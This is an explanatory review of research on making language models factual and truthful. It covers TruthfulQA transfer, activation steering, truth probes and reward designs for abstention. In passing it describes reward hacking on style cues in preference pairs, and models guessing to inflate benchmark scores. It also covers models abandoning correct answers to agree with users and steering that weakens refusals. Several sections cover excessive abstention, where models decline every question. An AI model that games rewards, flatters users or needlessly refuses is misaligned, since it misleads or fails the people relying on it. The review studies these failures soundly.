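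The effect on TruthfulQA was small. Training on short questions raised Qwen2's accuracy on written answers from 52.8 to 54.5%, or 14 more questions out of 817, and training on FactTune's biography and medical pairs gave the same score. Baichuan1 gained 3.6 points with short questions and 1.7 with FactTune. Short questions therefore have a clear advantage in breadth, but their advantage in resisting misconceptions is doubtful.

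Much larger gains on TruthfulQA came from FENCE, an evaluator that checks claims against a search engine, Wikipedia and a knowledge graph and explains its verdicts. In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used it to revise and rank a model's responses. When FENCE finds a false claim, the model must first label the claim true, false or unknown without help. If the label is "unknown", the claim is cut. Otherwise, the model corrects it using FENCE's explanation. FENCE then scores the original and revised responses, and the model is trained on the best responses with SFT and on pairs of responses with DPO.

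Preference training raised Llama-3-8B's factual precision on biographies from 51.0% to 65.4%. True claims per biography rose from 17.8 to 20.4, and false ones fell from 17.2 to 10.8. The trained model wrote more about famous people and less about obscure ones. Cutting unknown facts accounted for little of the gain in precision, since a version that corrected every false claim reached 64.4%. On TruthfulQA, the share of written answers that were both true and informative rose from 58.9% to 67.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 38.8% to 56.5% for Llama-2-7B.

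These TruthfulQA gains are not evidence of transfer from biographies, because Xie and colleagues trained on three questions from each of the benchmark's 38 categories and tested on the other 703. The training questions therefore covered the same kinds of misconception as the test questions, in the same style. The results for FactTune suggest how much this helps. It raised the TruthfulQA score by 5.7 points when Xie and colleagues used it to train Llama-3 on these questions, and by 1.7 points in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who trained on no TruthfulQA questions. The models and the scoring differed, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

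### Why some gains transfer

Much of the difference comes from the kind of response that the pairs reward. Biography pairs reward long texts with a high share of true claims, but contain no examples of rejecting a false premise. Their benefit carries over best to other long texts. Pairs of short answers help with short questions, even when the questions come from an unrelated quiz, and true-or-false pairs can help with false premises. A developer who wants all these improvements probably needs pairs of each kind.

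Preference training also works better when both responses in a pair come from the same source. When Zhang and colleagues paired GPT-4's reference answers with Baichuan1's own wrong answers, accuracy on their short questions fell from 48.2% to 5.4%. Accuracy was 49.1% when both the right and wrong answers came from GPT-4, and 58.3% when both came from Baichuan1. If the two responses differ in style as well as truth, the model can lower the loss by learning the style, which is a form of reward hacking. The failure of the retrieved biographies in FLAME's trial fits this explanation as well as the one about unknown facts, because the better and worse responses there also came from different sources.

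The successful short-question training had two other advantages whose effects no experiment has isolated. Its questions covered more than 20 subject areas instead of one or two, and the high view counts made it likely that the facts appeared many times in the pretraining data. Yuan and colleagues' quiz pairs lacked this breadth and were not filtered by view count, and they were added to biography pairs rather than replacing them. These differences may explain why training on short questions lowered their models' accuracy on false premises, while Zhang and colleagues saw small gains on misconceptions. The tests also differ, because many TruthfulQA questions have a sound premise but invite a wrong answer. A model that has become more likely to answer therefore loses less accuracy on them than on false-premise questions.

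## Training on truthfulness data and testing on factual questions

Training on preference pairs made from factual claims had mixed effects on TruthfulQA scores. Developers can also train a model to avoid misconceptions or hallucinated answers, then test whether it gets more facts right. Few researchers have tried this, and much of the evidence comes from methods that steer a model's internal activity instead of retraining it.

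### Steering with directions learned from TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues developed an early method of this kind, inference-time intervention (ITI), in 2023. They had noticed that a simple classifier could use LLaMA-7B's internal activity to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, although the model itself often wrote false ones. The two accuracies differed by 40 percentage points. ITI tries to close this gap by acting on the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer:

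1. Pair each question with its listed true and false answers, and record the activity of every head at the end of each pair.
2. Train a linear classifier, or probe, on each head to predict whether the answer is true. Many heads do no better than chance, but the best reaches 83%.
3. Keep the 48 best heads. For each, find the direction θ that leads from the average activity on false answers to the average on true ones, and the standard deviation σ of the activity along it.
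4. While the model writes, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head at every word. The number α sets the strength of the steering.

Using directions learned from 5% of the questions raised the share of true answers on TruthfulQA from 31.6% to 49.1%. It also raised the product of truth and informativeness from 30.5% to 43.5%, compared with 36.1% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Putting example questions with their answers in the prompt worked better than either method, raising the product to 49.5%.

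Li and colleagues then applied directions from TruthfulQA, with the same settings, to three other benchmarks. Natural Questions contains real Google queries, and TriviaQA contains questions written by trivia enthusiasts. For each question in these two benchmarks, GPT-4 wrote a plausible false answer, and the model passed if it assigned the correct answer a higher probability. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6 to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7 to 40.2% on MMLU. The gains on Natural Questions and MMLU were about the same in percentage points, although Li and colleagues describe the MMLU gain as stronger and suggest that MMLU's format resembles TruthfulQA's.

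These gains are weak evidence of better recall, because the model only had to rank answers it was given. Li and colleagues tested only the original and steered models on these benchmarks, so it is unknown whether SFT on TruthfulQA would have helped or hurt.

On TruthfulQA, stronger steering made the model answer "I have no comment" more often, and the product of truth and informativeness first rose and then fell. The loss of informativeness varied between models. In Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA, true answers rose from 55.6 to 88.6%, while the informative share (the product divided by the share of true answers) fell from about 93 to 84%. In Alpaca, another LLaMA-based chat model, true answers doubled and the informative share fell by only about 2 percentage points. One likely cause of the lost informativeness is that "I have no comment" is the reference answer to some TruthfulQA questions,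 so steering towards true answers also steers partly towards abstention. Steering can also affect safety. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that raising truthfulness can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, although Chaduvula and colleagues saw refusals improve after their factuality training.

### Steering only when an answer goes wrong

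ITI changes every answer, even correct ones. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, proposed a more selective method. After each new token, probes on 24 heads estimate the probability that the answer is going wrong. If the average estimate passes a threshold, the model rewrites the last ten tokens with steering, at a strength proportional to the estimate. Instead of using trained probes, a second version compares the current activity with the average activity for true and false answers.

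The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B-chat. The last two columns give MC2 scores on the two factual benchmarks, again using listed answers and directions learned from TruthfulQA.

| Method | True | Informative | Product | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.8% | 99.5% | 66.5% | 49.5 | 61.2 |
| ITI | 94.5% | 80.6% | 76.1% | 56.5 | 66.5 |
| Selective, with probes | 93.9% | 85.8% | 80.6% | 59.3 | 67.6 |
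| Selective, with averages | 88.4% | 95.0% | 83.9% | – | – |

Selective steering recovered some of the lost informativeness, and the version with averages recovered most of it but lost about 6 points of truth. Without stepping back, the product for the probe version fell to 62.1%, below that of the unsteered model, probably because a correction halfway through a false sentence comes too late.

Cheng and colleagues also found that stronger steering kept raising the multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA while the answers became less informative. A developer who chooses the steering strength by multiple-choice score will therefore get a more evasive model than one who chooses it by the product of the truthfulness and informativeness scores.

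They conclude from the last two columns that the directions capture general features of real-world truth. But both benchmarks, like TruthfulQA, use short questions with short answers, and a test in another format gave a different result.

### Faithful Finetuning and the FACTOR test

FACTOR gives a model the beginning of a passage from Wikipedia or the news, with one correct continuation and several false ones. The model passes if it assigns the correct continuation the highest probability. In *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, Hu, He and colleagues (2024) used FACTOR to compare steering with their own training method, F2. They also tested TruthX, another method that steers a model with a direction learned from TruthfulQA.

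| Model | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.4 | 58.6 | 23.6 | 41.2 |
| with ITI | 53.3 | 43.8 | 34.6 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 72.2 | 58.7 | 24.6 | 37.8 |
| with TruthX | 63.7 | 62.3 | 50.7 | 70.9 |
| with F2 | 74.9 | 61.1 | 24.5 | 38.6 |
| with TruthX and F2 | 65.4 | 63.7 | 51.4 | 74.0 |

ITI raised MC1 by 11 points but lowered FACTOR accuracy by 5 points on news and 15 on Wikipedia. TruthX doubled MC1 but lowered FACTOR accuracy by 8.5 points on news, while raising it by 3.6 on Wikipedia. These results are the clearest sign so far that training for truthfulness can reduce factual accuracy.

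The drop under ITI fits a side effect that Li and colleagues measured. In their main comparison, steering raised the model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.48, so the model gave the actual next token about 27% less probability on average. A model that predicts ordinary prose less well may also be worse at picking the right continuation of an article. The size of the drop is uncertain, however. ITI raised MC1 by only about 3 points in the original experiments, so Hu and colleagues may have steered the model more strongly or in a different setting.

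F2 changes the model's weights by training it on 10,000 HaluEval questions, each with the two answers and a supporting Wikipedia fact. The model learns to answer the question directly, to recall the fact from the question alone, and to answer from the question and the fact together. In the recall task, names and other central words count slightly more in the loss.

F2 produced almost the reverse of the steering results. Accuracy on FACTOR rose by 2.7 points for news and 2.4 for Wikipedia, while MC1 on TruthfulQA fell by one question and MC2 rose by 0.9 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that their training changed the weights too cautiously to match the steering methods on TruthfulQA. Another explanation is that F2 is closer to factuality training than its data set suggests. HaluEval contains hallucinated answers, but the F2 loss uses only the questions, facts and correct answers, so the model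 practises recalling facts but not rejecting falsehoods.

Adding F2 to TruthX raised all four scores, which suggests that the two objectives need not conflict. But the gain on MC1 was only six questions, and the combined model's scores match those of the training checkpoint with the highest MC2 on TruthfulQA. The model therefore seems to have been chosen partly on its test-set results. It also remained 6.8 points below the original Llama-2 on news.

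### Ordinary SFT and a three-stage alternative

Other training data can teach a model to reject falsehoods directly. In *From Misleading Queries to Accurate Answers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a large Qwen model insert misleading information into copies of 4,000 HaluEval questions. They kept only altered questions that closely resembled the originals and that a model got wrong more than half the time. One altered question asks in which "England football game" Malcolm Smith was named most valuable player. The untrained model answered the FA Premier League, but the right answer is Super Bowl XLVIII, an American football game.

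They trained four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on the 8,000 questions in two ways. One was ordinary SFT, and the other was a three-stage method in which the model learned to say whether a question was misleading, then to correct the question, and finally to answer it. In the HaluEval tests, the model answers yes or no to whether a given text is hallucinated. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. BLEURT automatically measures how close a written answer is in meaning to a reference answer. The table gives the change in points, averaged over the four models.

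| Test | Ordinary SFT | Three stages |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | +5.3 | +11.3 |
| HaluEval questions, misleading | +4.9 | +14.4 |
| HaluEval summaries | +3.7 | +15.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | +0.5 | +4.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, misleading | +1.0 | +5.9 |
| TruthfulQA, BLEURT × 100 | −0.1 | +3.6 |

Ordinary SFT helped most on the kinds of question used in training and did little for commonsense knowledge or TruthfulQA. It made Llama-3-8B worse on both commonsense tests, by 1.5 and 0.6 points, and lowered its BLEURT score by 1.8. Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary SFT brings little or no improvement outside the trained sets. This slightly understates the benefit, since all four models got better at judging summaries, though some of that improvement came from answering in the right format. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on summaries rose by 7.8 points, while the share of its verdicts without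 a clear yes or no fell from 13.7% to 8.7%.

The three-stage method did better on average on every test, but not necessarily because the models knew more. The first stage trains the model to give yes-or-no verdicts on misleading text, much as the HaluEval tests require. For Llama-3-8B, this stage alone produced 11.3 of the 15.9 points gained on HaluEval questions. The full method also gave the models more practice, because it reused the same questions in several tasks.

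None of these tests measures recall the way SimpleQA does. HaluEval questions come with a supporting passage, so a good verdict depends partly on faithfulness to that passage. The experiment shows that SFT on misleading questions transfers poorly to commonsense questions, but not how it affects the number of obscure facts a model gets right.

### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have trained the same model separately on truthfulness data, on factuality data and on both, and then tested every version for both truthfulness and factuality. Without that comparison, nobody can separate the effect of the training objective from differences in the model, the amount of data and the method. Such a study would also need to count right, wrong and declined answers separately.

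The closest experiment compares factuality with faithfulness rather than with truthfulness. *One SPACE to Rule Them All* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on TruthfulQA for factuality and on PDTB, a corpus of labelled relations between sentences, for faithfulness. During training, the model's patterns of internal activity for the two tasks moved further apart. The paper attributes a trade-off between factuality and faithfulness to this divergence and proposes editing only the part that the two patterns share. But TruthfulQA tests misconceptions more than recall, so the result doesn't show how a model trained for truthfulness would perform on a factuality test set.

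### Training and testing on halves of TruthfulQA

Researchers often split TruthfulQA into training and test sets because there is no large standard set of misconceptions to train on. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a review of ways to measure a model's confidence, uses one half for training and the other for testing. For many of their ITI results, Li and colleagues split the questions in half, learned the directions from each half in turn and tested them on the other.

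Training on one half and testing on the other keeps the test questions out of the training data, but the two halves are still very similar. The same people wrote both, and with 817 questions in 38 categories, a random split puts about eleven questions from an average category in each half. A model can learn that questions about superstitions usually call for "nothing happens", or pick up surface cues in how true answers are worded. Either would raise the score on the second half without helping on other factual questions. Each half also has only about 408 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way.

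In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much such a test can overstate progress. They trained several classifiers for Llama-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA to separate true answers from false ones, then tested them on unseen TruthfulQA questions and on eight other data sets. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Classifier | TruthfulQA | Eight other data sets |
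|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 63.0% | 63.3% |
| Probe (logistic regression) | 82.3% | 54.4% |
| Difference between averages | 77.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model as a judge | 79.5% | 56.5% |

All three trained classifiers did better than the simple question on TruthfulQA but worse on the other data sets. Fine-tuning the weights overfitted about as badly as the probe. The third method, which uses the same kind of direction that ITI adds during generation, did hardly better than guessing on the other data sets.

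Such a direction could still raise scores on Natural Questions. The eight data sets include summaries and story endings as well as factual questions, so the direction may do better on short answers than its average suggests. Steering may also make plausible falsehoods less likely even where the direction is a poor classifier.

### One internal direction for truth, or several

If a model had a single internal direction for truth, training it to use that direction better on misconceptions should also help with other facts. Liu and colleagues looked for such a direction by training probes on 41 data sets from 14 kinds of task and testing them on eight data sets from three other kinds. The probes reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 65% for asking the model. The variety of training data mattered much more than the quantity, and ten examples per data set worked about as well as 800.

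Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that a universal direction may exist, but most of the advantage came from summaries and from sentence and story completion. On the three sets of factual questions, the two types of probe averaged about 71%, compared with 69.5% for asking the model. Because the shared direction adds so little on factual questions, it offers only modest hope that truthfulness training will improve recall. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether changing activity along the direction changes what the model writes.

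In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that models have truth directions at every level of generality. A probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of these directions, so it can fail on other subjects even if a general direction exists. They tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, works of fiction and morality. They also tested two kinds of lying. In the first, the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. In the second, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the instruction.

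Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one (0.5 is guessing). Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on, and probes trained on one of the five kinds of true statement also did well on the other four. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. But a single probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on each of them, which suggests that a general direction exists and that the earlier probes failed because their training data was too narrow.

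The angle between two probes predicts how well one works on the other's data, provided the calculation gives more weight to directions along which the model's activity actually varies. For probe directions *a* and *b*, the measure is

*a*ᵀΣ*b* / √((*a*ᵀΣ*a*)(*b*ᵀΣ*b*))

where Σ is the covariance of the activity on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

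Training changes these angles. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on four of the kinds of true statement detected agreement with a mistaken user with an AUROC of 0.74 before post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model, and 0.62 after it. Fine-tuning can therefore separate kinds of truthfulness that were closer together in the base model. Ying and colleagues did not include popular misconceptions, so it is unclear how close those are to ordinary facts in the model.

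They also tested whether steering Llama-3.1-8B with these directions affects its factual answers on SimpleQA Verified. For each question, they measured the log of the ratio between the probability of the correct answer and that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one kind of data raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, an increase of about 5% in the ratio itself. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07.

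The specific directions worked by making the wrong answer less probable, and left the probability of the correct one unchanged. They had the most effect on questions where the model was already confident in the right answer, and almost none where it had favoured the wrong one. Steering of this kind can reinforce knowledge the model already uses, but it rarely corrects a mistake. The same mechanism could explain part of ITI's gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where the model also only had to rank a correct answer above a false one.

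## Rewarding correct answers, abstentions and errors differently

How often a model abstains when it doesn't know an answer depends largely on how its training scores abstentions and errors. In reinforcement learning, the developer has to choose these scores explicitly.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining makes some hallucinations unavoidable, and that later training fails to remove them because most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

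Their argument about pretraining treats a language model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability and rejects it otherwise. The share of false statements the model writes is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, if the model's probabilities roughly match the training text and false statements far outnumber true ones. Some facts follow no pattern the classifier could learn. A person's name, for example, doesn't indicate their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. When the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

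Later training could teach such a model to abstain, but a typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. The second model scores 64 and the first 60, even though the second made 36 errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks keep this scoring, so they want those benchmarks to stop penalising abstention.

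The arithmetic is beyond dispute. Kalai and colleagues also claim that developers train models to guess in order to get high benchmark scores, but they support this with argument rather than experiment. Experiments can show what happens to a model when its training reward has the same form as an accuracy score.

### The break-even rule

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, with *a* greater than *c*. If the model has a chance *q* of being right, an answer earns *qa* + (1 − *q*)*c* on average, and an abstention always earns *b*. Answering therefore pays when

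*qa* + (1 − *q*)*c* > *b*, or *q* > (*b* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*)

The table applies this rule to several sets of rewards.

| Correct | Abstention | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −4.5 | 82% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

Only the differences between the rewards affect how confident a model should be before it answers. Accuracy scoring (top row) has the same confidence threshold as a reward that deducts a point for errors and abstentions alike (second row), so both favour guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be correct. A developer who thinks an error does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good would want the model to answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

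The rule describes what would earn the most reward. A model may fail to follow it because it misestimates its chance of answering correctly, or because training doesn't lead it to the best policy.

### Two rewards in TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these rewards using GRPO. The two-valued reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-valued reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

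In GRPO, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group of one abstention and one error, the two-valued reward gives both responses −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The three-valued reward gives the abstention 0 and the error −1. The average is then −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the error −1. Training therefore makes the abstention more likely and the error less likely.

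Other groups show how the two rewards treat abstention when some responses are correct.

| Responses in the group | Reward | Correct | Abstention | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 abstention, 1 error | Two-valued | – | 0 | 0 |
| | Three-valued | – | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 correct, 1 abstention, 1 error | Two-valued | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| | Three-valued | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 1 correct, 1 abstention, 2 errors | Two-valued | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
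| | Three-valued | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |

The two-valued reward never makes abstention more likely, and makes it less likely whenever the group contains a correct answer. Abstention therefore dies out, and in the TruthRL experiments it soon fell almost to zero. With the three-valued reward, abstention becomes more likely when errors outnumber correct answers and less likely when the reverse is true. This applies the same 50% threshold to a sample of the model's own answers. Wei and colleagues say that every group with at least one correct answer discourages abstention, but the last row of the table is a counterexample.

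They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions from CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark. They tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. They define the hallucination rate as the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly. The table gives Llama's averages over the four sets when it answers without retrieved documents. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

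| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| GRPO, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| GRPO, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The two-valued reward produced the most correct answers, but the model may not have gained any knowledge. The original model declined about 15% of the questions, while the trained model answered all of them. Correct answers rose by 4.6 percentage points and errors by 10.2, so the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted stayed about the same.

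Compared with the original model, the three-valued reward cut errors by more than half and lowered the rate of correct answers by only 1.1 points. Compared with the two-valued reward, it gave a rate of correct answers 5.7 points lower and an error rate 42.8 points lower. The three-valued reward is therefore better than the two-valued one if the harm from an error is more than about an eighth of the benefit from a correct answer.

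With the three-valued reward, Qwen's correct answers fell more, from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its errors fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. The two-valued reward raised its correct answers to 28.6% and its errors to 70.6%.

When the models also received retrieved documents, the three-valued reward reduced errors with no loss of correct answers for Llama and only a small loss for Qwen. Compared with the original model, Llama's correct answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4% and its errors fell from 54.1% to 18.8%. Qwen's correct answers fell from 38.6% to 37.6% and its errors fell from 46.5% to 14.6%. The two-valued reward still gave Llama more correct answers (52.2%), but also more errors (47.7%). A model with retrieved documents can improve by reading them better as well as by recalling more facts, so the gain is partly in faithfulness to the documents.

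Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstention, which moves the break-even threshold. The results are for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstention | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 75% should make the model decline questions that it gets right between half and three quarters of the time. It lost 6.1 points of correct answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones, so about 63% of the lost answers were correct, as the rule predicts. When the threshold rose from 25 to 50%, only about 13% of the lost answers were correct, below the predicted 25 to 50%. Wei and colleagues call the neutral reward the best of the three, but they judge by correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the quantity the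 neutral reward trains for. Someone who considered an error twice as harmful as a correct answer is helpful would prefer the model trained with the +0.5 reward.

### R-Tuning and knowledge-aware rewards

R-Tuning is an older method that teaches abstention through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In Wei and colleagues' version, the original model answers each training question 256 times. If none of the answers is correct, "I don't know" replaces the reference answer. The model then trains on all the questions with ordinary SFT.

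R-Tuning lowered Llama's errors from 53.1% to 33.5%, but correct answers also fell, from 32.1% to 19.9%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was no better than the untrained model's. Part of the loss came from SFT itself, which reduced this accuracy to 25% when the training answers contained no abstentions. R-Tuning was better than that model at choosing which questions to answer. Training with the three-valued reward produced more correct answers and fewer errors than R-Tuning.

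The two methods differed more on tasks unlike the training questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the R-Tuned Llama declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%. The untrained model solved 83.0%, and the model trained with the three-valued reward solved 84.6%. Ordinary SFT also reduced the score, to 16.3%, probably because the model had learned to give short answers without working them out. This change of format probably explains part of R-Tuning's low score too, but R-Tuning also turned most attempts into abstentions.

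SFT can do less damage than this. Wei and colleagues also trained the model on its own reasoning, keeping only examples that ended in a correct answer or, for unknown questions, in "I don't know". The resulting model solved 79.5% of the GSM8K problems. On the factual questions, however, Llama's error rate was 56.8%, slightly higher than before the training.

The reward can also depend on whether a question is labelled known or unknown. The knowledge-aware variants use the same 256 answers to assign these labels before training. On an unknown question, an abstention earns +1 and any other response earns −1. Known questions keep the ordinary two- or three-valued reward. The table gives Llama's averages with retrieved documents.

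| Reward | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two-valued | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Two-valued, knowledge-aware | 50.0% | 38.3% |
| Three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% |
| Three-valued, knowledge-aware | 42.1% | 18.9% |

The labels helped the two-valued reward but not the three-valued one. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels, which describe the model before training, go out of date as its knowledge changes. A question also counts as known if the model answers it correctly just once in 256 attempts, so a question it gets right one time in a hundred has a 92% chance of being labelled known. The two-valued reward then pushes the model to guess on that question, even though its chance of being right is far below 50%. The three-valued reward doesn't need the labels, since the model's answers during training already show whether it is more often right or wrong.

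### Models that abstain on everything

The three-valued reward can also make models abstain too often. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same two models on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions and found that abstention often rose quickly early in training while accuracy fell. With the smallest batch size tried, 64, the model soon declined every question. Every advantage was then zero, so the model could not recover.

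They call this the abstention trap and attribute it to the mix of groups at the start of training. The model rarely got hard questions right, so most of the groups that affect abstention contained only errors and abstentions. Every such group makes abstention more likely. The model then declines more questions in general, including some it would have answered correctly, before it has learned to answer better.

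KARL changes both the reward and the order of training. The reward depends on whether the group for a question contains at least one correct answer:

- If it does, a correct answer earns +1, and errors and abstentions both earn −1.
- If it doesn't, an abstention earns +1 and an error −1.

Unlike the labels in the knowledge-aware variants, this test stays current as the model changes. Training has two stages. In the exploration stage, half of the questions use the new reward, and the other half use a simple reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Groups without a correct answer have no effect under the simple reward, so they no longer train the model to abstain. In the calibration stage, all questions use the new reward.

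The table shows the results for Llama on Natural Questions.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% | +6.4 |
| Correct answers only rewarded | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | +12.6 |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | +23.4 |
| KARL, new reward throughout | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | +22.0 |
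| KARL, exploration stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% | +19.2 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | +26.0 |

Here, rewarding only correct answers raised the share of correct answers by 17.6 points. Guessing on questions the original model had declined could explain at most 6 of those points, because it had declined only 6% of the questions. Some of the gain may come from learning what kind of answer the benchmark expects, but accuracy also rose by about 10 points on biomedical questions from another benchmark, BioASQ. The three-valued reward did not produce this improvement, and KARL produced only part of it.

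The new reward by itself did little, as the row for "new reward throughout" shows. In a group of only errors and abstentions, it gives the same advantages as the three-valued reward, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the larger gap between +1 and −1. Most of the benefit must therefore come from the exploration stage. But when Gao and colleagues used the simple reward for every question in that stage, the model stopped abstaining and never relearned to, because it no longer wrote any abstentions for the calibration stage to reward.

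KARL also makes the model attempt more answers. If seven of the eight responses in a group are attempts, abstaining on the eighth earns more under KARL's reward only if an attempt has less than about a 20% chance of being correct, compared with 50% under the three-valued reward. Consistent with this, KARL gave 7.8 points more correct answers than the three-valued reward and 5.2 points more wrong ones. KARL is the better choice unless an error does more than one and a half times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

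Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a reliability score, (1 − *U*)(1 − *F*) + *UT*, where *T*, *U* and *F* are the shares of correct, declined and wrong answers. With two models and four question sets, KARL came first in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Qwen on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, where the three-valued reward scored 91.1 and KARL 89.4. However, the score can rise when a model replaces abstentions with wrong answers. Because the three shares add up to one, the formula simplifies to *T* + *U*(1 − *U*). The second term depends only on how often the model abstains and is highest at 50%, whether or not the abstentions make sense. With the three-valued reward, Qwen answered 11.9% of Natural Questions correctly and 5.1% incorrectly, and declined 83.0%, for a reliability of 26.0. If it had answered another 33% of the questions wrongly instead of declining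 them, its reliability would have risen to 36.9.

KARL also beats the three-valued reward in seven of the eight comparisons when they are scored by correct answers minus wrong ones, so the evidence for KARL doesn't depend on the reliability score. The exception is Qwen on Natural Questions, where the three-valued reward gives +6.8 and KARL +2.1.

KARL also leads the model to decline fewer questions on unrelated tasks than the three-valued reward does. On BIG-Bench Hard, the three-valued reward lowered Llama's accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%, and the model declined 28.1% of the questions. With KARL, accuracy was 62.5% and the model declined 11.3%. R-Tuning transferred worst. The R-Tuned model declined 87.8% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, where the untrained Llama scored 81.7%.

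### How abstention removes the learning signal

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give a mathematical account of such collapses. They treat the decision to answer as a gate. The model answers with probability σ(*v*), where σ is the logistic function and *v* is a number that training adjusts. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error, answering a question earns *m* = *q* − λ(1 − *q*) on average. Each training step changes *v* in proportion to

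σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)]

The term with β comes from a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and its starting version, whose gate was at *v*₀. Developers often add this penalty to keep a model from drifting too far. But the factor in front multiplies both the reward and the penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. The reward and the penalty therefore have almost no effect on a model that has almost stopped answering.

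This does harm mainly when all questions share much of the same gate. If answering everything loses points on average, training on the many hard questions lowers the gate for the easy ones too. If the model decided about each question separately, *v* would rise for the questions it knows well, because *m* is positive for them. The developer may not notice the problem, because the average reward still climbs from a negative value towards zero.

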